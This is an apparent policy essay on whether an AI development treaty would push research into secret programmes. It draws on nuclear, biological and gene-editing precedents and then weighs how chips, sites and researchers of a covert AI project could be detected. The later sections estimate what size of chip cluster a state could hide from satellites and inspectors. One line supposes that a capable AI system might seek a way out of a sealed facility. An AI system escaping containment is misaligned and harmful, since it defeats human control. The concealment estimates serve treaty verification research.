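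Germany is the clearest case of a treaty pushing weapons work elsewhere. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it tanks, military aircraft and chemical weapons, so its army took this work abroad. Zilinskas mentions a proving ground near the Volga where German and Soviet units trained together in the 1920s with chemical and conventional weapons. The Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty, welcomed the expertise. These joint sites were small, however, and most of Germany's rearmament came after 1933, when Hitler's government disregarded the treaty and the Allies declined to enforce it.

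North Korea got the bomb even though inspectors found early signs of a problem. IAEA samples in 1992 did not match its account of its plutonium, which gave other governments more than a decade's warning, but they had no low-risk way to act on it. Reiter quotes an American general, Gary Luck, who warned that if the United States bombed North Korea's reactors as Israel had bombed Iraq's, the North Koreans "will be coming south". A deal in 1994 froze the known plutonium work for some years in return for aid, and International Security counts it as evidence that engagement contains such states better than isolation. The deal broke down after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate, but North Korea has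 kept the bomb.

Libya tried for three decades to build nuclear weapons and failed, and its enemies did little to cause the failure. Braut-Hegghammer reports that its scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without result, and that some did not turn up for work. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes for fear that the unsteady power supply would break it, and sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor. She argues that dictators such as Gaddafi and Saddam weaken state institutions to stay in power, which leaves those institutions unable to run a complicated project. Secrecy made this worse, because neither Libya nor Iraq could freely hire foreign experts or buy from the best suppliers.

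North Korea built Syria's reactor, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Israel destroyed the reactor in 2007, and no later Syrian attempt is known. This fits Braut-Hegghammer's suggestion that strikes work best against states with little nuclear industry of their own.

Iran's case is closer to Iraq's. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and the inspectors left. Some came back in August, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. By November 2025 the IAEA was reporting that it could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which totalled about 440 kilograms before the strikes. As at Osirak, the strikes probably set the programme back and certainly made what remained harder to monitor.

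### How many NPT members cheated, and how many succeeded

Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran are the best-documented cases of NPT parties that seem to have pursued nuclear weapons in secret. A looser count would add Romania, Yugoslavia, South Korea and Taiwan, which did smaller amounts of weapons-related work after joining. By these counts, five to nine of the treaty's 191 parties cheated, or roughly 3 to 5 per cent, and only North Korea got the bomb.

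The percentage makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because most of its members could not have built a bomb anyway. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, estimated that around 40 countries had the necessary know-how. If we count only those countries, between about an eighth and almost a quarter of them cheated. They are also a better comparison for frontier AI, because few countries could develop it.

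Three countries outside the NPT built nuclear weapons after it took effect in 1970: India, Pakistan and South Africa. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea joined the treaty, cheated and left. The Free Beacon essay counts India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea against the treaty and omits South Africa. It correctly says the treaty failed to deter Pakistan, but Pakistan, India and Israel never joined, so they broke no promise. Israel also doesn't belong on the list because it had probably assembled its first devices by 1967, before the treaty took effect.

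This is a better record than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The world had six or seven in 1975, depending on whether India's single test device counts, and it has nine today. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban at the time and may have chosen alarming figures. The treaty was also not the only reason for the low number, since American security guarantees held back many allies, and cost and difficult engineering held back others.

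The argument about AI depends less on the share of members who cheat than on whether anybody succeeds, which is what *p* stands for in the break-even formula. By that standard the NPT failed in 2006, when North Korea tested its bomb, but it had lasted 36 years, about as long as the drafters of the AI treaty think they might need. One success in the 56 years since 1970 is a rate of just under 2 per cent a year. A single event is weak evidence of the true rate, which standard statistical methods would put anywhere from about 0.05 to 10 per cent.

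The NPT also let the five strongest military powers of its day keep their nuclear weapons, and the countries known to have cheated on it were mostly poor or badly run. An AI treaty would have to restrain the United States and China. The nearest precedent for restraining such powers is the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet Union formally gave up biological weapons but kept making them. The Soviet Union might have complied better if the convention had included the inspections in the British draft.

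### Programmes that nobody found

Any count of countries that cheated on treaties omits those that were never caught. At the start of 1989, a careful observer would have had suspicions about Soviet biological weapons but no proof. At the start of 1990, the IAEA still had not found Iraq in violation. A defector exposed the Soviet programme and defeat in the Gulf War exposed Iraq's, so what historians now know depends a good deal on luck.

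Undiscovered programmes probably distort the nuclear record less than the biological one. A state with a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, and it is hard to test one unnoticed. Most nuclear programmes that are still secret therefore failed or stopped early, and counting them would raise the number of cheats but lower their success rate. South Africa is an exception, since it admitted to its bombs only in 1993, after dismantling them. Makers of biological weapons can test them in small quantities on a remote island and have less reason to reveal weapons they have promised not to own, so a successful programme could easily be absent from the record. Whether a hidden AI project would be more like a nuclear programme or a biological one depends partly on how much of its equipment outsiders can see.

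### Secrecy where no treaty applied

Weapons scientists work in secret whether or not their work is illegal. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for more than forty years before any treaty banned it. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the Soviet Union was fully prepared to use germ weapons if its enemies did. Zilinskas says the country's leaders considered the remark a gross indiscretion, although it revealed nothing illegal.

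The convention therefore cannot be blamed for all the secrecy that followed it, but it does seem to have added some. According to Zilinskas, the biological programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Few people knew of it even on the General Staff, and officials could not acknowledge it.

The legal American programme was more open. Leitenberg writes that the Pentagon carelessly published technical details of its biological bomblets in reports from 1962 and 1972, and that Soviet designers apparently acquired and copied them. This openness mainly helped another country to build a weapon, although critics of a ban often treat the openness of lawful research as a gain for safety.

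### The false accusation against Iraq in 2003

The surprise of 1991 probably made Western governments too ready to believe the worst of Iraq. Its nuclear programme ended with the war, but Iraqi leaders could not convince anyone of that. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that further disclosures were unlikely to get economic sanctions lifted, because each one confirmed that Iraq had lied before, but continued denial would not work either. Saddam also had trouble controlling the officials who were supposed to carry out his policy.

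UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. American investigators then searched the country and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Historians still disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq. Some think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, while others think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance (Stieb, 2023, *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*). Contributors to Duck of Minerva take the first view and stress the suspected nuclear programme. Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, focuses on the public debate, which failed to challenge the case for war although the information to do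 so was available. If an AI treaty permitted force against suspected cheats, states could attack because of an honest mistake or use the suspicion as a pretext.

Many accusations would be wrong even with good inspectors. Suppose a treaty has 190 members, one of which is cheating, and inspectors always catch a cheat but wrongly accuse 1 per cent of innocent members. They would accuse the guilty state and, on average, about two innocent ones, so each accusation would have only about a one in three chance of being right. A second, independent check would clear nearly all of the innocent, but governments may act before it is finished. In March 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, said that his remaining work in Iraq would take months, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

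## Whether secrecy made past work more dangerous

A hidden project can do great harm without reaching its goal. But a treaty adds only the danger that comes from making the work illegal, so the useful comparison is between accidents in banned programmes and accidents in secret programmes that were legal.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and drifted south over houses and a ceramics factory. Inhaled anthrax, a bacterial infection, usually kills within days unless it is quickly treated with antibiotics. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 deaths and 11 survivors, which makes this the largest documented outbreak of inhaled anthrax. The true toll may be higher, because the KGB confiscated the hospital records. *Epidemiological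 indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths.

The likely cause was a missing air filter. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Dhawan and colleagues write that somebody removed a clogged filter and the machines ran for several hours without one. Staff had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. All of this rests on later testimony, and Meselson and colleagues did not settle on a cause.

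Alibekov also said that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That seems far too high. About 1 to 2 per cent of the workers at the ceramics factory fell ill. If all 1.2 million people in Sverdlovsk had breathed as many spores as those workers did, the same rate would give 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

The Soviet military did not tell local health officials about the anthrax leak, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that those officials might have saved more lives if they had known. Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak. Meselson and colleagues' case list includes 62 deaths with known dates, 48 of them on or after that day. A warning from the military could have led to earlier antibiotic treatment, but nobody can say how many of those people it would have saved.

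Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Posters warned people not to eat meat that had not passed inspection, guards at road checkpoints burned it, and police shot stray dogs. Local clinics responded better, with a voluntary vaccination campaign that reached about 80 per cent of the 59,000 eligible people.

Some good scientists believed the false meat story. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, arranged for Soviet doctors to present it in the United States in 1988. The doctors described 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and the next year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

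He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed, when he was able to take a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The team had no hospital records, so it worked from a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They added names from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They then worked out where each victim had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

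Of the 66 patients whose whereabouts were known, 60 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Several victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended reserve training that began on 2 April at the army base next to Compound 19. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but seldom did so again that month. Sheep and cattle died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

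American intelligence agencies had reached the same conclusion about 12 years earlier, though partly for a bad reason. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes a CIA memorandum from about 1980 that cited the army's near-total control of the response as evidence of a weapons accident. But Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had played little part in the medical response. Meselson's team and American weapons specialists never agreed on the size of the leak. The team estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which could have come from permitted defensive research, while the specialists thought it must have been pounds.

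The work continued after the accident. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief, later said he had believed that the KGB's chairman had the laboratories scrapped, but then found that the army had moved them to another region. The Soviet Union also set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Alibekov developed a strain three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk.

### Secret accidents that broke no treaty

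In September 1957 a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded after its cooling system failed at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals that no treaty restricted. The explosion contaminated thousands of square kilometres. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away, some only after many months, and a local newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights.

The biologist Zhores Medvedev, living in exile in London, revealed the disaster in 1976. Sceptics in the West dismissed his account, so he gathered more evidence from Soviet papers on plants and animals in contaminated areas that omitted the source of the contamination. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989.

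Smallpox broke out in the Kazakh town of Aralsk in 1971, four years before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. According to RFE/RL (2002), the outbreak killed three people and infected seven others. Soviet officials wrote a secret report, which American researchers published in translation three decades later. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report*, say the virus may have come from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. A commentary in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* leaves open the possibility that the first patient caught it from someone on shore.

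The authorities at Aralsk responded secretly but vigorously. According to Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, they quarantined thousands of people, stopped all traffic in and out of the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people. The local doctors knew which disease they were treating, unlike the doctors in Sverdlovsk.

The United States hid accidents too. A review of medical records from its biological weapons programme found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, or about 16 a year. At least three people died. The army kept the deaths classified until Congress pressed it towards the end of the Vietnam War, and the full number of infections came out much later.

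| Accident | Was the work banned? | Known harm | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons programme, 1943–69 | No | 423 infections, at least three deaths | Deaths around the end of the Vietnam War, other infections much later |
| Mayak, 1957 | No | More than 10,000 people moved | Medvedev's account in 1976, Soviet admission in 1989 |
| Aralsk, 1971 | No | Three deaths, seven other infections | A retired general's account in 2001, Soviet report in 2002 |
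| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Yes | At least 66 deaths | Émigré newspaper in 1979, Yeltsin's admission in 1992 |

Mayak and Sverdlovsk are the best comparison, because the same government ran both sites in the same part of the country. The Soviet authorities lied about each accident and left people nearby in danger. They lied about Mayak even though no treaty banned the work there, so it is hard to blame the Biological Weapons Convention for the lies about Sverdlovsk. There is also no good evidence that the ban made the Sverdlovsk laboratory more careless. The missing filter that caused the leak could have happened at a legal plant, and nobody has a Soviet laboratory infection rate to compare with the American one.

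The ban probably did make the truth harder to admit. The Soviet government could acknowledge Mayak in 1989 as an old industrial disaster, but acknowledging the Sverdlovsk leak meant confessing that it had broken a treaty. A senior general in the Russian defence ministry was still denying the leak in 1998, six years after Yeltsin had admitted it.

But the ban also gave outsiders a reason to investigate. The CIA had reports of the Mayak explosion by about 1960 and did not publicise them. In contrast, the US government began accusing the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk within a year of the leak and continued throughout the 1980s, because the leak was evidence that the Soviets had broken the treaty. Sverdlovsk became public knowledge sooner than the other Soviet accidents in the table, although the collapse of the Soviet Union was a major reason for that.

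Openness seems to have mattered more than legality. In April 1955, batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus, which paralysed 164 people and killed 10. About 400,000 people had received the company's vaccine. Doctors outside the company could see who was falling ill and which vaccine they had received. After doctors reported a sharp rise in cases, the vaccine came off the market, within about two weeks of its release.

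Commercial research is not always so open. Dhawan and colleagues mention that a vaccine from a second manufacturer, Wyeth, caused 37 cases of polio in the same period, and that a report on them stayed confidential. They reviewed seven well-known outbreaks linked to laboratories or vaccines, most of them from lawful work, and found that delays and misinformation were common. Manheim and Lewis point out that even lawful researchers have reasons to keep quiet about an accident, because they may lose their funding or take the blame if they report it.

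The damage from driving AI research underground depends on where the research would otherwise have been done. If a treaty moved it from a company like Anthropic or OpenAI into a secret state laboratory, the public would lose access to most of what it can now learn about accidents. If governments were going to take frontier AI into classified programmes anyway, making those programmes illegal would do much less additional damage.

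### When biologists agreed to stop

Civilian research is a different test, because the scientists were working openly before the restrictions began. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists almost everywhere seem to have observed it until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules.

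The pause lasted only seven months, and scientists knew they would probably be able to start again. The pause also improved their habits. Manheim and Lewis credit Asilomar and an earlier meeting there with wider changes in laboratory safety, including recognition that mouth pipetting (sucking liquid into a glass tube by mouth) is dangerous.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria made cheating more tempting. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the government had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the first experiment only months later, from a magazine. In 1978 a Harvard team took its experiments to Porton Down, a British military research centre with a suitable laboratory, because American rules demanded the strictest containment for work with human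 genes. The research had moved to a more secure place, the opposite of what critics of an AI treaty expect. A rival team avoided the rule by making the insulin genes synthetically.

None of this restrained the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, because a professional agreement can do little to stop a government that wants a weapon.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which alters a virus in ways that may make it more infectious or deadly. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Officials halted 21 projects but later let 10 continue. In December 2017 they lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

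A funding pause leaves private and foreign laboratories free to do the same work, so the halted projects could easily have moved. There is little public evidence that any of them moved abroad. Some critics point to American funding for coronavirus research in Wuhan, which officials decided the pause did not cover. That grant began in mid-2014, before the pause, so the pause cannot have sent the work there. But the dispute over whether the pause should have covered the Wuhan experiments shows a weakness that an AI research ban would share. Officials had to judge in advance whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, and scientists could disagree with them in good faith.

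### He Jiankui's concealed experiment

The work of He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, best fits the critics' prediction. In November 2018, he announced that he had helped create the first babies with edited genomes. He had altered the CCR5 gene in human embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred researchers from implanting such embryos but carried no criminal penalty. Most scientists in the field also thought the method far too risky to try.

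He Jiankui hid his editing of human embryos from people who would have stopped it. A Chinese court found that he and his collaborators had forged ethical review documents. The consent forms described the project as an AIDS vaccine trial, and the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know he had edited them. His data suggested that the edits differed from the natural mutation he was trying to copy and that some cells might have been edited and others not. Several foreign scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some urged him not to do it, but none warned the public.

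A journalist found the clinical trial in a Chinese registry just before He Jiankui planned to reveal it himself. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

He Jiankui's carelessness supports the claim that a ban selects for reckless people, at least among private researchers. The comparison with legal research is less clear. A proper review board would almost certainly have rejected his proposal, so the likely alternative was no edited babies. The guidelines also seem to have discouraged nearly everybody else, since hundreds of laboratories had the necessary tools. He Jiankui also wanted fame, so he had to reveal his work eventually. Somebody building AI for military advantage would not have that reason to come forward.

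Editing embryos requires far less equipment than building frontier AI does today. He Jiankui needed a small team, ordinary laboratory supplies and access to a fertility clinic. If better algorithms eventually let a dozen people build dangerous AI on a few chips, his case will become a much closer precedent for secret AI research.

### Nuclear tests that really went underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 pushed nuclear testing underground, which made the testing safer for the public. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing in shafts and tunnels. The two superpowers carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

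The average radiation dose that people received from weapons tests nevertheless fell by more than 90% between its peak in 1963 and the end of the century, according to the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, which slowed the decline.

Containment came mostly from the rock and soil, but the treaty also gave testers a legal reason to be careful, because it prohibited underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Some tests still leaked. After a test called Baneberry released a large radioactive cloud in Nevada in December 1970, the United States stopped testing for about six months and tightened its procedures.

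The Partial Test Ban Treaty did very little to slow the arms race, because engineers could develop new warheads almost as well underground as above ground. An AI treaty that let armed forces continue their work in sealed facilities might similarly reduce accidents without delaying development much. Those facilities would also be less certain to contain an accident than underground test sites. Fallout stays in the rock unless the rock cracks, but a capable AI system might look for a way out, and people would want to use its results elsewhere.

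The test ban supports the case for inspected research more than the case against restriction. The underground tests were legal, and rivals could detect most of them with seismometers. The treaty improved safety by allowing work to continue under conditions that reduced the harm, and those conditions would not apply to a covert AI project.

### Helping a rival to lock its warheads

Rivals who know about each other's dangerous work can sometimes help make it safer. In the early 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar protection, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would be as deadly as a deliberate one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly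 so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines such offers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) through American decisions about whether to help the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. He argues that a government's willingness to help is not enough when the technology is complicated. A speech can convey the general idea of a lock, but installing a modern one takes practical knowledge that engineers find hard to write down. Scientists from rival countries are unlikely to share that knowledge unless they trust one another.

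The China case supports him. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange in the 1990s, and Chinese scientists were interested in warhead locks, but the United States never shared the technology. The exchange collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Rivalry and the fear of espionage were bigger obstacles to sharing than the NPT, which recognises China as a nuclear-armed state.

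Non-proliferation rules mattered more in Pakistan's case. The NPT forbids its nuclear-armed members to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts Pakistan among those other states even though Pakistan has the bomb. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon. By 2007 the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, providing training, detection equipment, helicopters and night-vision goggles. But the Bush administration did not hand over the locks, partly because it decided doing so would be illegal. Pakistani officials were also wary of an American device, which they suspected might contain a secret switch to disable the weapon.

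The rules therefore blocked help with the weapon itself but not with the guards and buildings around it. The rules have sometimes interfered with civilian safety too. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended its exchanges with Indian regulators on power reactor safety for several years, although an accident at an Indian reactor would have harmed people who had nothing to do with the bomb.

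An AI treaty could repeat this mistake. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could not assist forbidden research in a country outside the treaty, and much safety advice might count as assistance. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the warhead locks as a precedent for helping China make AI safer, but warns that such help could also advance Chinese capabilities. It suggests the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting instead of technical matters. Those subjects are safer to share, but would be of limited use to a team that did not know how to control its own system.

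### Cooperation that treaties made easier

Treaties have also enabled a good deal of safety work. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments agreed on two conventions through the IAEA. One requires a state to report a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how states can ask for help. A 1994 convention committed members to submit reports on the safety of their nuclear power stations for review by the other members. But these agreements cover nuclear power far better than they cover weapons, and a government has to admit to an accident before anybody can help.

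The largest effort involving weapons came after the Soviet Union broke up. Under a programme created by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet republics. American engineers and officials helped remove thousands of warheads from service and protect others in storage and transit. The arms treaties of the time gave the work a shared purpose. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up the warheads on their territory and join the NPT, and the American law made aid depend on a country's commitment to its arms control obligations.

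Some of that help reached the banned biological programme. Wampler and Blanton report that Kazakhstan let American scientists and officials into Stepnogorsk in 1995, where the visitors found a plant that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The United States later paid to dismantle it. But by 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Kazakhstan had no reason to protect its secrets. Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and most of its nuclear security work with the United States ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

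Relations with China have also deteriorated, but more slowly. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that brought American and Chinese specialists together from 2014 to 2020, partly to protect nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists. The two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. However, experts from both countries met at the centre for two days of unofficial talks in July 2026. A treaty on AI could give such contacts a legal basis and a budget, but it would be unlikely to sustain them if the two governments fell out.

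A state running a covert AI project would be cut off from most of this help even if relations were good. Kennedy's officials could offer advice on locks because everybody knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. A treaty member that asked how to contain a forbidden AI system would reveal the project. The draft treaty could reduce this problem by promising lighter penalties to a state that reports its own violation and asks for help. Such a promise might also encourage cheating, since a government could start a project knowing that it could later report itself and receive a lighter penalty.

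## Whether a hidden AI project could be found and how far it could get

A government that wanted to build frontier AI in secret would need chips, buildings with enough electricity and cooling, and skilled people. How much outsiders could notice depends mostly on the scale of the work. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas a researcher can test many ideas on one machine in an afternoon.

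### Tracing chips to their owners

Inspectors would find it easiest to count chips at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing more on chips than on data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the necessary processors, while there are thousands of data centres, most without AI chips.

If a treaty tracked every new chip, a covert project would have to rely mainly on chips sold before the treaty began. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Many of those probably belong to small firms and universities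 with nothing to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is reasonable only if the known owners tell the truth, and a company might lie if its own government were running the covert project. An inspector who knows who owns a chip also may not know where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

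### Chip smuggling under American export controls

The best current evidence of how many chips are smuggled past export controls comes from China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's computing capacity for AI. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

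Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say had left the legal supply chain, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusted that total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected cases, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, and got 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first estimate depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

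Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Customs data also suggest a large illegal trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

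American prosecutors have brought several large smuggling cases this year. In March they charged a senior vice-president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, two of the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. The executive has pleaded not guilty. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that in October the authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, over servers worth more than $300 million.

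In November the US government announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Officials had been looking into the company since 2024 and had visited it in June 2025. The announcement contained no charges, according to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, which also reports that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported that the Commerce Department would generally require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries.

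The Megaspeed case suggests that suspicions would be hard to settle quickly. A gap of about 50,000 chips, enough for a serious covert project, was still unresolved two years after officials became suspicious.

A treaty should be harder to evade than these export controls. Reselling smuggled chips is legal inside China today, and Chinese police have no reason to help American investigators. If China joined a treaty, its government would have to find the chips and place them in declared facilities. But if the Chinese government wanted a covert project, smuggled chips would be an obvious source, because foreign inspectors have no complete record of them. China would have a similar problem checking American compliance, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and Beijing would depend on their sales records to count them.

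### What satellites and electricity records can show

A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, nearly all of which becomes heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the chips would fit in about 2,000 square metres but would need a large cooling plant, which would look odd on a building of that size. They cite a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

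Smaller sites are much less distinctive. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment similar to that used in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need honest records from the local electricity company, whereas they could use satellite images without anyone's permission.

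Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on one study of public data, and intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites. But they also assume that nobody is trying to hide. They could not rule out that a state making a serious effort could conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

Searching for large buildings also becomes less effective as engineers get better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They expect that a government could afford the extra cost of linking several such clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) agrees that spreading out training would weaken these searches, but notes that whistleblowers and records of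 who has held each chip would still be useful.

Monitoring is far easier at sites that governments have declared. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. The comparison seems fair for declared sites, but inspectors can't inspect a site they don't know about.

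### Researchers and whistleblowers

A hidden project's researchers may be easier to notice than the small building they work in. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview them about where they work and look into any who drop out of sight. Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual recruitment or payments. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

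A research ban would make it harder to detect a secret project by noticing that scientists have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. Under an AI treaty, researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too.

Scher proposes paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. He models the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission scheme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests using lie detectors for extra screening, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that they are reliable.

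A covert project's chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of exposure is 18 per cent in the first year and 63 per cent over five years. The real chance could be much lower in a police state, since the Soviet biological weapons programme employed far more than 200 people and stayed secret for years.

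### Small experiments and large training runs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing the experiments in each method's original paper used. As mentioned earlier, about half needed less capacity than eight H100s provide. A limit on total operations, set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have ruled out only about half.

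The transformer is one of the 36. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight of the chips then available. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, eight H100s could repeat them in three and a half hours. Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

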